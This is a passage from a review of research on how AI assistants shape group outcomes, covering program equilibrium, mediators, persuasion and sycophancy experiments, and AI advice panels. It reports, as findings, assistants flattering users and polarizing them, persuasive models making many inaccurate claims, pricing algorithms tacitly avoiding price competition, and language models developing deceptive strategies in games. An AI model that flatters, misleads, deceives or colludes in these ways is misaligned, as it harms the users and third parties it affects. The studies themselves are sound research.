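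Users would tend to prefer assistants that get them what they want, so competition could favor those that commit fastest and most firmly. Robert may come to trust Rita less, even if neither of them realizes that an assistant caused the problem. This matters little for a dinner, but it would matter a great deal if they were elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care. Assistants can also commit too early by mistake. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose actions affect other people, describes scheduling agents that finalized plans before confirming that everyone was available.

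A commitment is credible only if nobody can easily take it back, which gives users a reason to remove human control. If both sides do so, they can end up with incompatible commitments that harm them both, like two drivers who crash in a game of chicken. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and designing commitments that the parties can renegotiate. But if the parties can easily back out, their useful promises also become less credible.

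The driver without a steering wheel has made an unconditional commitment to go straight. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, explain that a conditional commitment, such as "I will cooperate if and only if you do", can solve a dilemma that an unconditional one cannot. If three of the neighbors commit to contributing only if all four do, the fourth gets 16 by contributing and 10 by refusing, so even the most selfish assistant will recommend contributing. But blackmail is also a conditional commitment, so technology that makes promises more credible can also make threats more credible.

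### Programs that read each other

People find it hard to prove that they will keep a conditional promise because nobody can inspect their intentions, but a computer program can be open to inspection. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses this difference to make cooperation possible in a game played only once.

In the public goods game with two players, each gets 16 if both contribute. If one defects, the defector gets 18 and the other gets 8. If both defect, each keeps 10. Now suppose that instead of choosing directly, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Both submit a program that contributes if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both contribute. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 10. Neither can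 gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proves that the method extends to any number of players, and to any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. In the four-player game, that minimum is 10. Programs can therefore sustain the fair outcome, in which everyone gets 16, but also one in which the same neighbor always gets 22 and the others get 12. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Readable programs make cooperation possible, but the players still have to agree on which cooperative outcome to sustain.

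Matching texts exactly is also fragile, since an extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs would make both defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a more tolerant program. It imitates tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Real assistants are much harder to read than these programs. Their behavior depends on billions of numerical settings and on private information about the user, and a company could display one program while it runs another. An assistant could instead write a short program for a particular agreement and let a trusted computer run it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games of this kind and found that both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. According to Hammond and colleagues, this kind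 of mutual transparency had no practical application as of 2025.

Assistants built on the same model might cooperate without reading each other. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. It would then compare 16 with 10 and contribute. The similarity that makes errors correlated could therefore help in a public goods game, where everyone should do the same thing, but it does harm where people need to spread out. When Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) warned 50 GPT agents that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty (*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*).

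### Assistants as mediators

A mediator can achieve much the same result as readable programs. The four neighbors could let one trusted system decide for them, with the rule that it contributes everyone's money if all four sign up and nobody's if anyone refuses. Each neighbor ends up with 16 if all sign up and 10 if anyone refuses, so a loyal assistant would recommend signing up. In the dinner example, a mediator could learn both preferences without revealing either, then choose a compromise or have Rita and Robert take turns. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that in settings such as trade negotiations, assistants could also search through far more possible agreements than people can discuss face to face.

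The users must trust the mediator, which is hard if the company that runs it has an interest in the outcome. Cooperation among its users can also harm other people. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations, which found that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were far simpler than today's assistants, but the study suggests that they had learned to avoid competing on price, which was bad for drivers.

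### Tipping points and circuit breakers

Cooperation may be harder to restore than to destroy. Hintze and Adami demonstrate this by adding punishment to the public goods game. Suppose that people from a large population play in random groups of four, and that every contributor helps to fine defectors. A defector among three contributors loses 7 in fines, while a contributor among three defectors spends 1 on imposing them. Their equations then give

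average advantage of contributing = 2.5 × multiplier − 3 − 8 × share of defectors

With a multiplier of 1.6 and no defectors, contributing yields 1 more than defecting, so cooperation holds. If the multiplier falls below 1.2, defecting becomes the better choice and spreads. Once almost everyone defects, hardly anyone is left to impose fines, and contributing becomes the better choice again only if the multiplier rises above 4.4. Returning the multiplier to 1.6 therefore does not restore cooperation unless more than seven-eighths of the population contributes at the same time.

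Assistants could push a community past such a point without changing the multiplier. If they helped defectors stay anonymous, and the typical fine fell from 7 to below 6, cooperation would break down even with a multiplier of 1.6.

Hintze and Adami confirmed the pattern in simulations with 1,024 players. *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013) reports a similar pattern in a related game on networks, but it depended heavily on how much conditions changed. Neither model includes AI, and nobody has found such a tipping point in a real community of assistant users.

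Gabriel and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" to interrupt harmful feedback. The name comes from stock markets. On May 6, 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as automated selling set off more selling. An automatic pause in trading interrupted the selling, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. For AI agents, Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behavior crosses a threshold, and limits on how often agents update or how many can interact.

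Pauses suit fast processes that someone can measure. If thousands of assistants found a better interest rate and moved their users' savings out of one bank, the bank would see the withdrawals within minutes, and a pause would stop them. A platform can also act before agents start copying one another. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that a prediction market could delay showing agents the overall pattern of bets, so that they do not all follow the earliest ones.

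A gradual loss of cooperation is much harder to interrupt, because no one measures people's willingness to contribute minute by minute. The intervention also has to come early enough. In the worked example, switching off the assistants and restoring the original fines would let cooperation recover if 10% of people were defecting, but at 15% it would continue to collapse even then.

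## Experiments on what people believe after talking to an assistant

The mathematical models of shared opinion assume that people respond to what an AI writes, and randomized experiments measure how strongly they do. The results depend on whether people are using the assistant to look something up or the assistant has been told to persuade them. In experiments on looking things up, as when a voter asks ChatGPT what a new law does, assistants have informed people at least about as well as the alternatives. Experiments with assistants instructed to change people's minds, as a campaign's chatbot would be, have found large shifts in opinion.

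### Looking up political facts

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested whether people who research politics with an assistant end up more misinformed than people who search the web. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they ran the trials after a survey showed that some British voters already used chatbots this way. They recruited 1,147 UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

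Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Half of the statements were true (for example, that nearly 1,000 knife offences take place in the UK every week) and half were false (for example, that the prison population had tripled in ten years). The study randomly assigned participants to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. They researched two of the four topics and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics served as a control, showing how much ratings change simply because people answer twice.

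After doing research, both groups believed the true statements more and the false ones less, by a combined 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The difference between assistants and web search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Trust and political opinions also changed about the same amount in both groups. People with an assistant spent 17.9 minutes on the two tasks, and web searchers spent 19.8.

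This result does not prove that assistants and search are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference below 0.05 as negligible, but the interval extends past 0.05 in both directions. The true difference could favor search by as much as a third of the average gain, or assistants by as much as half of it. The answer key also has flaws. It counts as true the claim that renewables provide half of UK energy, but that is true only of electricity, so a chatbot that corrected the claim would have lowered its user's score.

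In a separate trial, 1,711 people used ordinary GPT-4o, a sycophantic version or a persuasive version. The sycophantic version received the user's political opinions and an instruction to tell them what they wanted to hear. The persuasive version was instructed to argue for one side of the issue, chosen at random. Neither changed how much people learned compared with the ordinary version (difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

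However, the persuasive version could use only accurate information and logical arguments, and it argued each side about half the time. If it moved half its users toward harsher prison sentences and the other half away from them, the two shifts would largely cancel in the average. The trial is therefore evidence that truthful but one-sided help did little damage to factual knowledge, though not good evidence that people kept their opinions.

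The trials covered one country, four topics and sessions of about 20 minutes. Luettgau and colleagues tested models from 2024, not the newer chatbots that search the web as they answer. Many search engines now show an AI summary with the results, which makes it harder to find a comparison group that uses no AI.

### A chatbot for the voter guide

An assistant can clearly do better than the alternative when it works from a reliable document. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that used GPT-4o mini to answer questions from California's official voter guide, which ran to 144 pages in 2024. The chatbot could retrieve text only from the guide.

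In October 2024, 1,463 California voters each took a five-question quiz about a November ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for drug and theft crimes. Half could use the chatbot, and half could use a web version of the guide. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

The chatbot cut the error rate from 24.3% to 10.6% on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide. It made no difference to accuracy when the answer was in the opening pages, and it slowed people down by about five seconds on those questions. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to a harder question, though much of that drop may be because they gave fewer wrong answers.

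A week later, 1,169 of the voters took a similar quiz without either tool, and the two groups scored the same, so the chatbot had helped people find answers but not remember them. Ash and colleagues also found no clear effect on whether or how people said they had voted. Only about 13% of the guide group chose to reopen the guide during the week, and the chatbot group was no more likely to return to the chatbot.

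### Assistants with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion. UK adults gave 76,977 responses between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The study covered 707 positions, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

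GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by 10.5 points, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted them by 11.8. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will sway voters mainly by tailoring its arguments to each of them.

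Post-training mattered more than model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

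The instructions given to the AI also affected how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's own moral values. The most persuasive was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can".

### AI against expert persuaders

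Large effects would matter less if skilled people could achieve them too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested whether they can. Its 6,923 participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were instructed to rely on information. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on ten UK policy questions, compared with a non-political chat.

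| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
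| AI systems | an instruction to provide information | about 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how much they had persuaded the other person in each earlier conversation, and what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates for debaters and online workers exceeded the AI's average.

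The AI was also better at persuading people to give small sums of real money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. Professional canvassers have extensive practice in live conversation, but in the experiment they could not use their voice, their face or any existing relationship with the other person. The software also prevented everyone from pasting prepared text, so the human persuaders may have been slower than they would be in a real campaign.

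Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

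### Why many claims persuade, and why accuracy suffers

An AI can put far more information into a conversation than a person can. In the contest with experts, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg, Wagner and their team also tested a version limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

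Other comparisons support the same explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims a group made accounted for 89% of the variation in how much it changed people's views. In the *Science* study, each additional claim was associated with a further change of 0.3 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular person, and people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments cannot show which of these reasons apply. The slower version also differed from the ordinary one in speed and length, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

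The models tended to be less accurate when they made more claims. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the open models. The newer GPT-4o, which post-training had made more persuasive than its predecessor, was also 12.5 points less accurate.

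The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average combination made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average combination.

Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims may run out of well-supported facts for one side of an argument and start to guess. The reward model scored replies only on how much they would persuade the reader, so it did not reward stopping at that point.

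Readers did not penalize falsehoods either. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Accuracy therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the system. They can improve it, because the trade-off is not inevitable. Some of the AI models in that contest were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

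### Candidates in real elections

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one of them.

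David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the conversations moved people by "a couple of percentage points", more than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Many participants were still leaning the same way a month later. Likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward Harris, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI. As in the British experiments, calm arguments based on evidence worked better than psychological techniques such as storytelling.

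The 3.9 points are a shift on a 100-point preference scale, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still strongly prefers Trump. The shift would affect an election mainly by changing the votes of people who start near the middle, or by making some people less likely to vote.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same method can lead people toward the truth. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then had a chatbot respond to their specific reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by 22%, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), and the reduction was still present two months later. Earlier research had shown that people often keep relying on a false claim after someone corrects it, so a lasting effect from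 one conversation was surprising.

In later work, Costello and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. Persuasion depended on facts, as in the experiments on political persuasion. But a chatbot can also assemble claims to support a false conclusion. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can talk people into conspiracy beliefs too, so the operator decides which side the technique supports.

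Rani and colleagues asked whether such conversations also teach people to recognize false news on their own. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions, judging whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and then judged new items without help.

People's accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the discussions than before. This gain came from a chatbot that was nearly always right, because Rani and colleagues had removed the six of 55 items that it misjudged in testing. People who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. An equally influential chatbot that was wrong more often would have misled many people.

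The skill did not carry over to new items. At the start of a session, before any help, people were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, which could be due to chance. On the new items at the end of a session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks, almost entirely because people missed more fabricated stories.

Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot or were tired after using it. But everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it is unclear how much accuracy would have fallen without it. Boredom or harder items in the last session could explain part of the drop. There is better evidence that people gained no lasting skill than that they lost skill, and the lack of lasting gain matches the BallotBot result, where the advantage was gone a week later.

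A chatbot's style may affect how well people spot fabricated items on their own. People whose conversations contained more guiding questions tended to do better (correlation 0.46), while people whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to do worse (−0.31). These correlations come from a small exploratory analysis and do not show that the chatbot's style caused the difference. That would be easy to test by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives the answer.

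### How no effect and a large effect fit together

Luettgau and colleagues found no difference between assistants and web search, while the persuasion experiments found shifts of around ten points. The results are compatible because the researchers compared different things.

One difference is the comparison group. Luettgau and colleagues compared assistants with another good source of information, whereas the persuasion experiments compared a one-sided conversation with no political conversation. Both sources in the UK trials increased people's knowledge, so the assistants there also had an effect when they are not measured against the other source.

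The researchers also measured different outcomes. Suppose a chatbot gives someone ten accurate facts that all favor a higher minimum wage. A quiz would show that the person knows more about the minimum wage, and an opinion survey might show that they have become more supportive of raising it. Neither would show that the chatbot left out the ten best facts on the other side.

Finally, the instructions differed. In the main UK trial, the assistants had no goal beyond answering the question. The persuasion experiments had every model argue for a set position and measured movement toward it, so opposite shifts could not cancel out. People seem safe enough with an assistant meant to inform them, but they have little protection against one instructed to persuade them. The null result is therefore reassuring about ordinary products as they were in 2024, but not about the same models run by an operator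 with an agenda.

### From a paid conversation to a real electorate

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid participants to have a political conversation, but a campaign first has to get voters to start one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include that step by estimating the cost of persuading one voter.

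Researchers first compared chatbots with human messages in surveys. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. It made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as an AI or as a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues.

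Chen and colleagues then recruited people for chatbot conversations in three ways and recorded the cost. Dividing the cost of one exposure by its lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded voter. For example, if a conversation costs $2.39 and has a 5% chance of lastingly changing a voter's opinion, a campaign needs 20 conversations on average, or about $48, to persuade one voter.

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
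|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat with people who clicked on a Facebook or Instagram advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat with paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The journal version, which appeared in 2026, gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

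Chatbots appear to have an advantage because Chen and colleagues assumed that they keep 100% of their survey effect in real life, while an advertisement keeps only 1% because viewers at home pay less attention. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was about 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbots' effect, since people who reached the chatbot through the advertisements engaged with it less than paid participants did.

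They also conclude that traditional methods are much easier to scale. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes even under the 1% assumption. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, which limits a campaign on that platform to about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 on Facebook and Instagram, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing that advertisement to 130 million American adults might win 57,000 votes, but only if the response rate held up and every conversation worked as well as in the survey.

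In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive. A stronger effect lowers the cost per voter persuaded, but it doesn't make more people accept the invitation to chat.

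That obstacle limits a campaign that has to attract voters to its own chatbot, but not a company whose assistant people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to such assistants every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Most of the experiments measured the effect of a single conversation, so they cannot show whether a slight slant would build up over months of everyday questions or fade between conversations.

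## Experiments on whether shared advice makes judgments more alike

An assistant that gives everyone similar information should bring their judgments closer together, but a sycophantic one may push people who already disagree further apart. Experiments have found both effects, under different conditions.

Agreement can be good or bad. If an assistant helps ten people find the right figure for the same tax bill, their agreement is a gain. But if it leads them all to the same wrong figure, nobody has a different answer that might reveal the mistake. Some questions, such as whether to accept higher inflation in return for higher incomes, have no right answer. Agreement on those may mean that people have weighed the same arguments, or only that they have adopted the assistant's priorities.

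### Sycophantic advice that narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how sycophantic advice affects a wide range of decisions. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of 30. These included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, and how much tax a household owes. After reading each problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made their choice, either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

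The ordinary version of the assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments in an average conversation did so. Among people who decided alone, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). Yet a conversation with the ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts.

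The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It widened by the same standard in one task, which asked people how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the assistant would instead make choices less alike. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy first, which may have made that answer more likely.

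Flattering advice need not distort behavior if people expect it. Suppose one person plans to invest $90 and another $30, and an assistant's neutral advice would be $60. To please them, it suggests $70 to the first person and $50 to the second. If both know that it shifts its advice by $10 toward what the user wants, they can work out that its neutral advice would be $60, and they move toward each other as if they had received that advice. If it instead shifts its advice by $20, suggesting $80 and $40, while they still allow for only $10, they will infer $70 and $50, and their plans will still converge, but less.

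Two results fit this explanation. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chance to learn its habits, converged more than people who used it less. And when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the assistant to make users feel confident in their leaning, the share of its arguments supporting that leaning rose to 77% and the convergence disappeared, leaving the gap about the same as among people who had decided alone. Sycophancy therefore does push people apart, but the information the ordinary assistant provided outweighed that push. In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary assistant also made smaller errors.

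The size of the convergence is less certain than its direction. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their choice had to switch to the other option, and even random changes would narrow the gap between the two groups. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced choices in those tasks with how certain people were about the better option, the average convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also compared group averages, which don't show whether individuals became more likely to make the same mistake.

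Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The ordinary version of the assistant in the experiment was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of these models. Models released since 2024 showed no trend toward more sycophancy.

### When political attitudes became more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's views, told another to question them, and gave a third no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih,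 2026).

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Neither set of experiments found that ordinary assistants moved people further apart on average. When assistants were instructed to be agreeable, attitudes became more extreme in the political experiments, whereas the economic decisions only stopped converging. This may be because a person's position on gun control is often part of their identity, while few people have a settled view on how to divide $3 with a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on identity and conflict.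 For example, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that it made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

Both teams also found that the content of a reply mattered more than its tone. In the third political experiment, the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on the extremity of people's attitudes only when the chatbots supplied facts. Without facts, agreement and validation made the conversation more enjoyable but did not make attitudes more extreme. In the economic tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the change in people's choices better than flattery did. Removing a chatbot's compliments would probably reduce the harm less than correcting its one-sided selection of facts.

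Users' preferences are less clear. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenged them, and regarded the sycophantic one as unbiased. In the economic experiment, people rated the extra-sycophantic assistant slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Both results could hold if people like about as much agreement as current assistants provide. But the favorable result in the economic tasks may depend on users correcting for the assistant's slant, and people who think a chatbot is unbiased have no reason to do that.

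Confirming people's beliefs can also do harm when political loyalty is not involved. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule and received feedback that tended to either confirm or contradict their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI use may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favor of existing beliefs.

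### Advice from several AIs at once

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people make better decisions when they consult several AIs instead of one. In their main study, 260 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site each made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The AIs were decision trees, simple statistical models that were each right in exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o put the explanations of their predictions into ordinary language.

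Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the median participant scored 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers did not clearly affect predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect than how many there were. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when the majority contradicted their first answer.

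| Task | Panel's majority was right: switched to the right answer | Panel's majority was wrong: kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income, all three AIs agreed | 90% | 21% |
| Income, one AI dissented | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, all three AIs agreed | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending, one AI dissented | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, all three AIs agreed | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, one AI dissented | 37% | 65% |

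A single dissenter made people roughly twice as likely or more to keep a right answer (nearly twice in the reoffending task), but it also made them less willing to accept a good correction. In panels of five, advice still improved accuracy on all three tasks when one AI dissented, but on none when the panel split three to two. Some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random. Cases on which all the advisers agreed may have differed in other ways from those that divided them, so the comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

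Some participants said they felt pressure to go along with the majority, while others treated the majority view as evidence, which makes sense if the advisers err independently. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be right in 34.3% of cases and all be wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If the three are copies of one model, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. A user who sees three matching answers cannot tell whether the advisers' errors are independent, and real assistants share many errors.

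### What happens to the majority's answer

The rates in the table also show how advice can help individuals and harm the group. Suppose 64% of a large population would answer an income question correctly without help, and everyone sees the same unanimous panel. If the panel is right, 90% of those who were wrong switch, which raises the share with the right answer to 96%. If it is wrong, only 21% of those who were right keep their answer, and the share falls to 13%.

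The average person gains from this advice if the panel is right more than about 61% of the time. But the majority would have been right on such a question without the advice, so the panel can only make the majority's verdict worse. The advice can help the majority on questions that most people would get wrong, because a correct panel can reverse the outcome. Whether a population gains as a group therefore depends on whether the assistant tends to be right on the questions that the majority gets wrong.

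In the experiment, each participant received a separate selection from 30 to 36 advisers, so people did not all see the same wrong advice. People who all used a single popular assistant would be more likely to see the same wrong advice.

There is little direct evidence on how AI advice changes people's pooled estimates. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a preregistered experiment in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate, even when researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. But more accurate individual forecasts do not guarantee a more accurate average. Spiro notes that merely seeing other people's predictions can reduce the variety of opinion and make a crowd's pooled answer worse.

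Experiments without human participants suggest what a better system would need. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had language models discuss their estimates in small groups. Discussion gave groups of different models smaller collective errors than pooling their independent answers would have, but it did not help groups of copies of one model. Douven points out, however, that widely spread estimates are not enough by themselves. An assistant that removed a crowd's wild guesses would make the remaining answers more alike and might still improve their average.

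### Stories and ideas

Variety has a value of its own in stories, product ideas and research topics, because a second copy of even a good idea adds little. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarizes an early and influential experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024. Writers who received story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that evaluators rated as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

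An assistant probably makes people's judgments more alike by suggesting similar things to different people. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a brainstorming experiment in which people with ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike for this reason, a similarity no one could have noticed from their own list alone.

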